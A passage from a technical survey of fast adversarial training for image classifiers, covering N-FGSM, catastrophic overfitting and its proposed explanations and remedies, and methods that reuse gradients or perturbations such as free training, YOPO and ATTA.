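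Much of the time saved on ImageNet again came from the schedule. Training started with small images, so the first six epochs took 20 minutes each, while the last three took 96 minutes each. At 96 minutes per epoch, all 15 epochs would have taken 24 hours. Using 16-bit arithmetic saved another 2.5 hours. Wong and colleagues didn't run PGD on ImageNet, but by the K+1 rule, PGD-7 on this schedule would have taken about 49 hours.

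### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

The random start has a limited range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to only 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, went further with a method called N-FGSM, which treats the noise as a change to the training image instead of as part of the attack:

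1. Draw noise η, with each value uniform between −k and k, where k is normally 2ε.
2. Add it to the image: x_aug = x + η.
3. Take a full FGSM step from there: x′ = x_aug + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_aug, y)).
4. Update the weights on x′, without clipping it back to within ε of x.

A training image can therefore differ from the original by up to 3ε in any pixel value, although the test budget is still ε. The attack takes the same two passes as FGSM.

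Clipping would defeat the purpose of the stronger noise. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120, the budget is 8 levels and the noise adds 16, giving 136. The gradient step then moves the value to either 144 or 128. Clipping to the range from 112 to 128 gives 128 in both cases, so the noise alone determines the result. De Jorge and colleagues measured this across whole images and found that clipping shrank the contribution of the gradient step and lowered robust accuracy.

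N-FGSM is evidence against the idea that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. At ε = 8/255, the root-mean-square change to each value is 8/255 for plain FGSM, about 7/255 with Wong and colleagues' random start, and about 12/255 with N-FGSM, yet N-FGSM is the most stable of the three. Larger perturbations don't help by themselves, since increasing the FGSM step without adding noise still led to 0% robust accuracy. A larger step also needs more noise. With k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave 0%.

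The most likely explanation is that noise keeps the loss close to linear around each image, which is when a single step works well. De Jorge and colleagues found a distorted loss surface around the images after training with FGSM or the ordinary random start at a large budget, but not after training with N-FGSM. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compared four ways of altering training images: adding noise, cutting out patches, pasting in patches from other images, and blending images. Only noise made the loss more linear. According to the paper, a loss is close to linear when random noise barely changes its gradient, and training on noisy images encourages this directly.

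Random noise also does much less harm to clean accuracy than an adversarial change of similar size. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign, a method that explicitly penalises nonlinearity, with about a third of the compute. N-FGSM is also more consistent than the ordinary random start. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the ordinary random start's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of more than five points across three CIFAR-10 runs.

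### When one step is enough

When the loss is not linear, doubling FGSM's budget ε doubles the increase in loss that the gradient predicts but roughly quadruples the error from curvature. This error can be small at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, until catastrophic overfitting set in, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

The ImageNet runs of de Jorge and colleagues show the effect of the budget. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts. Its figures at 2/255 and 4/255 are all below those of Wong and colleagues, so the figures in the table are best compared only with each other.

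| Training | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |

Plain FGSM was as good as the other methods up to 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and then failed completely at 6/255.

One-step training is much safer when it starts from a model that is already robust. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) adapted a robust image classifier to new datasets. Training with plain FGSM took a quarter of the time of PGD-7 training, and its robust accuracy was on average only 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Adding a random start or GradAlign did not help. On Caltech256, one of the datasets, catastrophic overfitting occurred at 16/255 and the gap grew to 10 points.

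Even without catastrophic overfitting, single-step training produces less robust models than multi-step training. When Zhao and Bagchi trained only the final layer of the classifier, FGSM remained stable up to 32/255, but its gap to PGD grew from 1.1 points at 8/255 to 5.9 at 32/255, where the FGSM model was only about half as robust as the PGD model. The same pattern appears in training from scratch. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy of 22.24% for the random-start method with early stopping and 30.65% for PGD-10. De Jorge and colleagues found that N-FGSM also falls further behind PGD-10 as the budget grows. Large budgets also reduce clean accuracy, a problem that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues were still trying to solve in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026).

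### Sparse perturbations

One-step training is much harder under an ℓ0 budget, which lets the attacker change only a few pixels but by any amount. In an ℓ∞ attack, every pixel changes and the attacker only has to choose the direction of each change. In an ℓ0 attack, the attacker must also choose which pixels to change, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to pick 20 pixels from a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient is a poor guide to this choice because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while an ℓ0 attack can turn a black pixel white.

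Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 models against sparse attacks and tested them with a sparse version of AutoAttack that could change up to 20 pixels. Training with 20 attack steps gave 36.2% robust accuracy, and training with one step gave 0.0%.

The failure was traced to the choice of pixels. The one-step model classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images under the one-step attack. Scaling the perturbations down to a fifth of their size reduced accuracy only to 69.1%, and no other scale reduced it further. The damaging perturbations were on entirely different pixels. Adjusting the size of the perturbation therefore does little here, and a random start did not prevent the failure either.

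Sparse budgets also make the weights harder to train. A small weight update can change which pixels are most damaging to attack, which abruptly changes the gradient for the next update. Zhong and colleagues proved a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations, and that distance can be very large when the two affect different pixels. They also measured sharper curvature in the sparse training loss than in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 versions, even with a budget of one pixel.

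Fast-LS-ℓ0 makes the loss smoother. It replaces the fixed labels with soft labels, which are based on the model's own predictions and spread some probability over other classes. It also combines the loss on the clean image with the loss on the attacked one, and adds the noise from N-FGSM, which may help by disturbing more pixels. Noise alone gave 0.3% robust accuracy, the combined loss alone gave 2.6%, and soft labels alone gave 29.3%. All three together gave 63.0% in 50 minutes of training. A 20-step version with the same additions reached 65.5% but took 5 hours and 22 minutes.

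The gap was wider on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 200 pixels. One-step training took 44 hours and reached 72.4%, while 20-step training took 360 hours and reached 77.8%.

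## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, caused the 0% figures for ℓ∞ attacks in the previous section. The collapse is easy to miss because the model stays robust to the attack used in training.

### The collapse batch by batch

Most papers measure robustness once per epoch, which shows the collapse only as a single drop. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and saved both the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. At each update, the new average is 0.9995 times the old one plus 0.0005 times the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates.

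All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table compares the current weights at the last checkpoint before the collapse with those at the next checkpoint, 100 batches later.

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD attack directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means both attacks push the image in the same direction, and 0 means they push in perpendicular directions. Clean accuracy rises because FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the model is in effect training on clean images. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and the cosine for them stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

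The images fail at different times. Among 1,000 validation images, 16% of those the model had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image. Most of these early failures had a small margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained model, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

An experiment in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* supports this. Zhao and colleagues split each batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. The model tolerated the larger budget on high-confidence images but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence images received it.

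Whether training collapses also depends partly on chance. On ImageNet at a budget of 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same budget. Extra attack steps don't always prevent collapse. On CIFAR-10, PGD-2 and free adversarial training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than FGSM.

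Robust overfitting is a separate, more gradual problem in which robustness on test images declines while robustness on training images keeps improving. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) saw test robustness peak at epoch 108 of a 200-epoch run.

### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear within the budget, the condition FGSM relies on, with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

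cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ),

averaged over images x and random noise η drawn from within the budget. It equals 1 when the loss is linear there. In their CIFAR-10 run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% at the same time, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

When the two-feature classifier from the first section is linear, the gradients at the original input and at the FGSM point have a cosine of 1. Adding the term 40(x₁ − 0.6)² lowers the cosine to −0.57, and FGSM overshoots.

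A very small network can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer and four filters at a budget of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies pixel-level noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

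They also explained why FGSM training works at first. For a one-layer network with random initial weights and very many filters and image patches, they proved that gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 for small perturbation budgets. In an untrained ResNet-18, it was 0.85. A single gradient step is therefore accurate at the start of training, and the loss becomes strongly curved only later.

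Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To reduce the penalty, the program must differentiate a quantity that is itself built from gradients, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. With GradAlign, their models did not collapse even at a budget of 32/255 or after 200 epochs of training. This is good evidence that curvature is a cause of the collapse and not just a symptom, because the penalty acts on curvature directly. It doesn't explain why training makes the loss so curved in the first place.

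### Fixed perturbation sizes

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) attributes the curvature to the attack itself. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount each time, so the model can lower its loss at exactly that distance from the image and nowhere else, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting. The table shows how two CIFAR-10 models respond to test attacks of different sizes.

| Training | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
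|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (collapsed) | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| N-FGSM | FGSM | 69.31% | 62.83% | 50.26% | 39.73% | 31.36% |
| | PGD | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |

The N-FGSM model loses accuracy steadily as the attack grows, but the collapsed model is far more accurate at 5/255 than at 3/255. Its loss must therefore rise and then fall again along the attack direction. PGD finds the high-loss region that a full FGSM step skips.

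Teymourian and colleagues conclude that varied perturbations prevent the collapse, and they credit N-FGSM's success to the variety its noise adds. Two experiments count against variety as the main factor. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test from the previous section, PGD-10 training worked just as well with only corner perturbations. Teymourian and colleagues also removed parts of their own method, described below, in tests on a dataset of tissue images. Removing the random step sizes barely changed accuracy under PGD-10, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the rule that adapts the step to the curvature of the loss lowered it to 17.23%, so using the right step size seems to matter much more than varying it.

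### Learned triggers

A model has a backdoor if an input pattern, called a trigger, controls its answer. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a collapsed model has learned to treat FGSM perturbations as triggers. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described.

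To test whether the collapse depends on a pattern shared across a class, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a penalty that pushes new perturbations away from their class average. If the collapse does depend on such a pattern, the penalty should prevent it. They trained ResNet-18 at a budget of 16/255, using FGSM with a random start. Without the penalty, the final model had 0.00% AutoAttack accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the penalty, neither model collapsed, and accuracy was 14.76% on CIFAR-10 and 8.16% on CIFAR-100.

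The result fits the trigger account but doesn't establish it, since a penalty that changes the gradients could stabilise training for other reasons. Some of their other measurements fit the account less well. The perturbations for different classes formed separate clusters before the collapse, but the clusters overlapped completely afterwards, whereas class-specific triggers would be expected to produce the opposite change. Zhao and colleagues reply that the triggers make up only a small part of each perturbation.

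They also point out that collapsed models can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, as though the attack added information about the label. Their collapsed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 correctly classified 39.40% of clean images and 47.41% of FGSM images. But it also correctly classified 52.36% of images with only random noise added, which contains no information about the label. A simpler explanation for this model is that it had trained only on noisy images and did worse without the noise.

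### Weight drift

Pan asks why training doesn't correct the collapse. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, each consisting of the averaged weights w̄ and the current weights w, Pan measured models along the straight line between them:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), for α from 0 to 1.

The attack was recomputed at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six lines that ended in collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, with most of the drop beyond α = 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so the gradient does almost nothing to push them back.

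Pan also argues informally that averaging cancels the drift. Averaging does cancel fluctuations that are independent from one batch to the next, but not drift that builds up. In an unbiased random walk, for example, the average position still has about a third of the variance of the latest position.

A simpler reason why the averaged weights don't collapse at the same time is that they lag behind. After 100 batches, the new weights make up only about 5% of the average. Lag can't be the whole explanation, because in seven of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights still had not collapsed when training ended. In the other four, they collapsed between 6 and 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, they eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

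### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. The weights may drift because the training loss doesn't constrain them. The drift makes the loss around each image more curved, so FGSM overshoots the harmful perturbations and the model trains on examples that no longer make it robust. Epsilon overfitting describes the shape of that curvature. Triggers, if they exist, would be one way for the model to keep its loss low on FGSM examples.

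Accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A model that has learned a trigger should have a lower loss, but Pan's measurements show almost no change. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, however, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which suggests that the loss does fall.

Pan's training labels may explain part of the disagreement. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which in its usual form assigns 64% probability to the correct class and 4% to each of the other nine. With these labels, the loss can't fall below 1.44, and a model that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a band of 7.5% on either side covers about a third of the range between these two values, so the line may be less flat than the percentage makes it seem.

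They also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed models have a few unusually large weights, and suspect that these weights carry the response to the trigger. Pan found the damage spread widely. Restoring the 20% of weight arrays that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy model. Both findings could be true, because an array can change a lot without containing extreme weights. But Pan's result makes it unlikely that repairing a small part of a deep network would be enough.

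### Remedies that change the attack

Random starts and N-FGSM, covered in the previous section, add noise before the gradient step. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the step instead. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its sign and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss along p is a quadratic curve, a trial step of length α is enough to estimate the step that raises the loss most:

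α* = α / (1 − r), where r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁.

Here pᵀg′ is the slope of the loss along p after the step, and ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g, is the slope before it. If the slope hasn't changed, r is 1, the loss is linear in that direction, and the largest allowed step is best.

For the curved two-feature classifier, a trial step of 0.1 gives r = −0.63 and an estimate of α* = 0.061. The true optimum along p is 0.0625. The shorter step lowers the score to 0.044, compared with 0.1 for the full FGSM step. The classifier still answers correctly, because the adversarial examples for this input lie off the line that p defines, so changing the step length can't reach them.

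In training, SORA does the following:

1. Add random noise to each image and compute g.
2. For each pixel value, draw a step length at random between 0 and α*, and move the value by that amount in the direction p.
3. Update the weights on the result. The same backward pass also yields g′.
4. Update a running average of r and set α* for the next batch to 0.02 / (1 − r), with a maximum of 2ε.

SORA needs no extra passes because it uses the step length computed on one batch for the next batch. At ε = 8/255, the maximum step length is 16/255, and the step shrinks only when r falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 this rarely happened after the first few batches, so SORA took nearly the largest step throughout. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.64%, almost the same as N-FGSM's 48.73%.

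The difference was much larger on PathMNIST, which has about 90,000 small training images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The table gives results for PreActResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

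N-FGSM can work on PathMNIST if its gradient step is halved, which raised its accuracy under PGD-10 to 37.08%, but the same change lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Needing several trial runs on each new dataset removes much of a method's speed advantage. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on every dataset, but they had chosen two of them using PathMNIST, which gave SORA some advantage there. SORA has no clear lead at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it reached 27.12% under PGD-10, compared with 29.23% for N-FGSM, though SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

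Because low-confidence images set off the collapse, another change to the attack is to give them a smaller budget. In *Mitigating Error Amplification*, Zhao and colleagues rank the images in each batch by confidence and vary the budget from 4/255 for the least confident to 12/255 for the most. In a simpler test, they split each batch into 32 groups and cut the budget to 4/255 only for the least confident group. This raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points.

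### Remedies that change the loss

GradAlign gives the most direct control over curvature, but its results outside the original experiments are mixed. Zhao and colleagues saw it collapse in all three CIFAR-10 runs at a perturbation budget of 16/255, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found it stable. On PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the best reached only 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10.

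According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, penalizing differences between the model's class scores on clean and noisy images, instead of differences between its gradients, halves GradAlign's training time and gives better results. This penalty avoids the second differentiation that GradAlign needs.

### Remedies that change the weights

Zhao and colleagues tried repairing collapsed models with one epoch of training on clean images, a standard way to remove a backdoor. It restored robustness, but the collapse tended to return once FGSM training resumed. Their longer-lasting remedy penalises unusually large weights. For each weight w in a convolutional layer whose average absolute weight is w̄, the penalty is approximately

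exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|.

The penalty is negligible for most weights but grows very quickly once a weight differs from w̄ by more than about ten times w̄. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept all three runs stable and raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 0.00% to 15.70%. A standard penalty on the squared size of all weights didn't prevent the collapse, and clipping large weights only sometimes did.

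Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones when robustness drops. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. It resets the weights if three conditions hold:

- accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far;
- at least three epochs have passed since the last reset;
- there have been fewer than five resets.

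Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because healthy runs never dropped by more than 6.5, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to 50.61% AutoAttack accuracy. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.94%.

The resets work only with a suitable training method. Pan's version trains on clean images with a one-step attack and adds two penalties on the difference between the model's scores for clean and attacked images, one applied to each image separately and the other to the whole batch. This requires three forward passes per batch. A full run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD training.

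The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, measured under the FastAT Benchmark protocol, which a later section describes. LIET, from the label-information paper mentioned above, was the best or second-best of the earlier fast methods on each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
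| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method therefore matches averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10 and slightly exceeds it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with about half the computation. The resets explain little of this performance, since none occurred in the reported runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. The results on those two datasets come from the two penalties, whose strengths Pan adjusted for each dataset.

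On CIFAR-10, two of four runs without resets collapsed to about 7.5%. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, but only one of them needed resetting. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a control run, resetting the same run once, at a fixed epoch just before its collapse, gave 49.99%, which offers some further support for resetting.

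Resets did not prevent plain FGSM training from failing. It finished at 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's 37.28% without resets. Training collapsed again after returning to the averaged weights, and the average became less robust over time. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Resetting to the averaged weights is useful only if the training method can keep them robust.

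### Detecting a collapse

Evaluating with a weak attack can make a model seem to gain robustness while it is losing it. During the collapse in Pan's runs, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell towards zero. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, in which the loss close to each image becomes so flat that a short attack stalls, while a longer one still reaches an adversarial example.

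The results of Teymourian and colleagues suggest a second reason. Three steps of 2/255 in a constant direction move a pixel value by 6/255, and their collapsed model was over 90% accurate on FGSM examples of nearly that size. PGD-10 has more steps, so it can change direction and find the perturbations in between.

The table compares the quantities a training program could monitor.

| Quantity | Change around the collapse | Extra computation |
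|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Rises | Very little |
| Accuracy under FGSM | Rises | Very little |
| Accuracy under PGD-3 | Rises | Three attack steps |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | Falls during the collapse | Ten attack steps |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | Falls over the preceding 200 to 300 batches | A multi-step attack |
| PertAlign | Starts falling about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy separate | Almost none |

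PertAlign, introduced with SORA, is the cosine between the gradient FGSM uses and the gradient at the image it produces. One-step training already computes nearly everything needed to calculate it. In the FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues examined, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, before the two accuracies visibly separated at about batch 3,825. Gradient alignment gave an equally early warning but needs extra passes. Checking once per epoch can miss even the longer warning period that Pan found.

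Testing a model with a strong attack on held-out images can also miss collapse. At the end of training, one of Pan's collapsed models still had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, and its attack directions still agreed (cosine 0.854). But on the test images, its accuracy was 92.6% without an attack and 25.6% under PGD-50.

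## Reusing gradients and perturbations

One-step training saves compute by taking fewer attack steps, but this makes it prone to catastrophic overfitting. Training can also save compute by reusing gradients or perturbations already computed, whether for the same image, other images or other models.

### One backward pass for two updates

A backward pass works from the loss back through the layers. It yields the gradient for the weights along the way and can yield the gradient for the image at the end, at little extra cost. PGD-K training spends K passes on image gradients and a separate one on the weight gradient. Free adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, takes both from the same pass. It replays each batch m times in a row:

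1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward and backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the image gradient to δ, and clip every value to between −ε and ε.
4. After m replays, move to the next batch and keep δ as its starting point.

The program also divides the number of epochs by m, so the number of weight updates stays the same. If m is 4, training takes 22 or 23 epochs instead of 90. Each image still goes through about 90 forward-backward passes, compared with 360 for PGD-3 training.

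The perturbations are cruder than those of PGD. Step 3 uses a gradient from before the weight update in step 2, so δ is always one update behind the weights. The first pass over each batch uses a perturbation made for other images. With m = 8, this affects one update in eight. Because δ starts at zero and every step has the full length ε, each component of δ can only be −ε, 0 or ε.

On CIFAR-10, this was still enough to match PGD-7 training in about a seventh of the time.

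| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Replaying shows the model the same images several times in a row, and the model goes through the whole dataset less often. When Shafahi and colleagues replayed batches in ordinary training, with no attack, clean accuracy fell as m grew. The drop was small at first, and even with m = 16 the model was more accurate on clean images than the PGD-7 model.

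The side effect is clearer on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four P100 GPUs in under 50 hours, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. With m = 4, clean accuracy was 64.4% and accuracy under PGD-50 was 43.4%. With m = 8, they fell to 58.1% and 40.0%.

Free training was also less accurate than training with a very short PGD attack. At 4/255, PGD-2 training reached 36.4% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 31.9% for free training with m = 4, and its clean accuracy was 3.9 points higher. PGD-2 training took 10,435 minutes, and free training took 3,016. Free training of the larger ResNet-152 reached 36.0% under PGD-50 and would have taken about 7,200 minutes on the same machine, but the larger network is also slower to run after training.

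Free training did less well in later tests. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured 42.17% AutoAttack accuracy for free training with m = 8, compared with 48.68% for PGD training. Free training took 215 minutes and PGD training took 265. The similar times suggest they ran free training for all 110 epochs instead of dividing that number by m, so it probably fell short even with eight times its intended compute.

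### Keeping most attack steps in the first layer

A perturbation enters a network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack step uses is

∇_δ L = J(x + δ)ᵀ p,

where p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the image. Computing p takes a full forward and backward pass, but multiplying it by Jᵀ involves only the first layer. A small attack step changes p only slightly, so a program can keep the old p for several steps and recompute only the cheap part.

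Zhang and colleagues derived YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once") from control theory by treating the layers as moments in time and the weights and the perturbation as opposing players. Under Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best strategies in such a game must satisfy, the perturbation is directly tied only to the first layer's weights.

YOPO-m-n makes m full passes over a batch and takes n attack steps after each one, holding p fixed during those steps. Each full pass also yields a weight gradient, and YOPO sums these gradients for a single weight update. YOPO-5-3 therefore takes 15 attack steps with five full passes.

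Those 15 steps are less effective than 15 steps of PGD. If the first layer is a plain convolution, which is linear, J is the same everywhere. With p fixed, all n steps point in the same direction and have the same effect as one step n times as long. Reusing p for more steps adds new information only if the first layer contains a nonlinear operation.

The table shows the WideResNet-34-10 runs on CIFAR-10. The total number of passes is the number of epochs times the passes per epoch.

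| Training | Epochs | Full passes per image per epoch | Total passes per image | Minutes | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 105 | 11 | 1,155 | 2,713 | 47.04% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 476 | 47.98% |
| YOPO-3-5 | 40 | 3 | 120 | 299 | 43.04% |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10. Cutting the passes per epoch from 11 to 5 accounts for a factor of 2.2, and training for 40 epochs instead of 105 accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6. YOPO-3-5 takes the same 15 attack steps as YOPO-5-3 but was almost five points less robust, so the number of full passes matters more than the number of steps that reuse a gradient.

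Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that free training updates the weights after every pass, while YOPO updates them only after finishing with the batch. Zhang and colleagues prefer the later update because most optimisers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if that average fills up with gradients from a single batch.

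### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

An adversarial example made against earlier weights can still be a good starting point for the next attack. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made examples against a model's weights from each of the three previous epochs and tested them on its current weights. The examples kept more than 93% of their strength, measured either by errors caused or by loss. Examples from separately trained copies of the network transferred less well. A model's weights change little between neighbouring epochs, so its decision boundaries stay in nearly the same places.

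Their method, ATTA, stores each image's perturbation and starts the next epoch's attack from it, so the attack builds up over many epochs even with one step per epoch. We can see the effect in the curved two-feature classifier from the first section if we hold its weights fixed and take one step of 0.025 per epoch.

| Epoch | Stored example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.575, 0.525) | 0.10 |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.55) | 0.05 |
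| 3 | (0.575, 0.575) | 0.00 |
| 4 | (0.55, 0.60) | −0.05 |

By the fourth epoch, the stored example is the one that PGD found with four consecutive steps. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that taking one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as running PGD-12 from scratch.

Random cropping makes it harder to reuse perturbations from one epoch to the next. The usual CIFAR-10 augmentation adds a four-pixel border around each 32×32 image, cuts out a random 32×32 piece and flips it left to right half the time. There are 81 possible crops, each with or without a flip, so an image looks the same in two successive epochs only about once in 162 times. The rest of the time, the stored perturbation does not line up with the image.

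ATTA therefore stores the perturbation for the whole bordered image. After each attack, it undoes the flip and the crop and writes the new values back to the corresponding pixels. The table shows the effect of this with one attack step per epoch.

| Handling of random crops and flips | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| No crops or flips | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Crops and flips, perturbation reused as it is | 91.65% | 42.55% |
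| Crops and flips, perturbation realigned | 85.71% | 50.96% |

The high clean accuracy in the middle row suggests that the misaligned perturbations were weak. Early in training, the weights also change too quickly for old perturbations to be useful, so ATTA discards them every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and restarts from small random noise.

With one step per epoch, ATTA trained a WideResNet-34-10 in 134 minutes. PGD-10 training took 2,027 minutes and reached a lower accuracy under PGD-20, 47.07%. Part of this 15-fold speed-up again comes from a shorter schedule. ATTA with ten steps needs as many passes per epoch as PGD-10 training but took only 690 minutes, so about a threefold speed-up does not come from reuse. The shorter schedule may also explain some of ATTA's extra robustness, since it leaves less time for robust overfitting. These tests predate AutoAttack.

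On ImageNet at 2/255, ATTA with two steps took 97 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti. It reached 43.6% accuracy under PGD-50, about the same as free training, but its clean accuracy was 3.7 points lower.

### Past perturbations as starting points for FGSM

Jia and colleagues came to the same idea from catastrophic overfitting. They noticed that PGD-2 training did not collapse in their runs, although plain FGSM training collapsed after about 20 epochs and FGSM with a random start after about 70. PGD-2 is FGSM with an adversarial starting point, for which it pays an extra pass. A past perturbation provides such a starting point without that pass. Their method, FGSM-PGI, has three versions:

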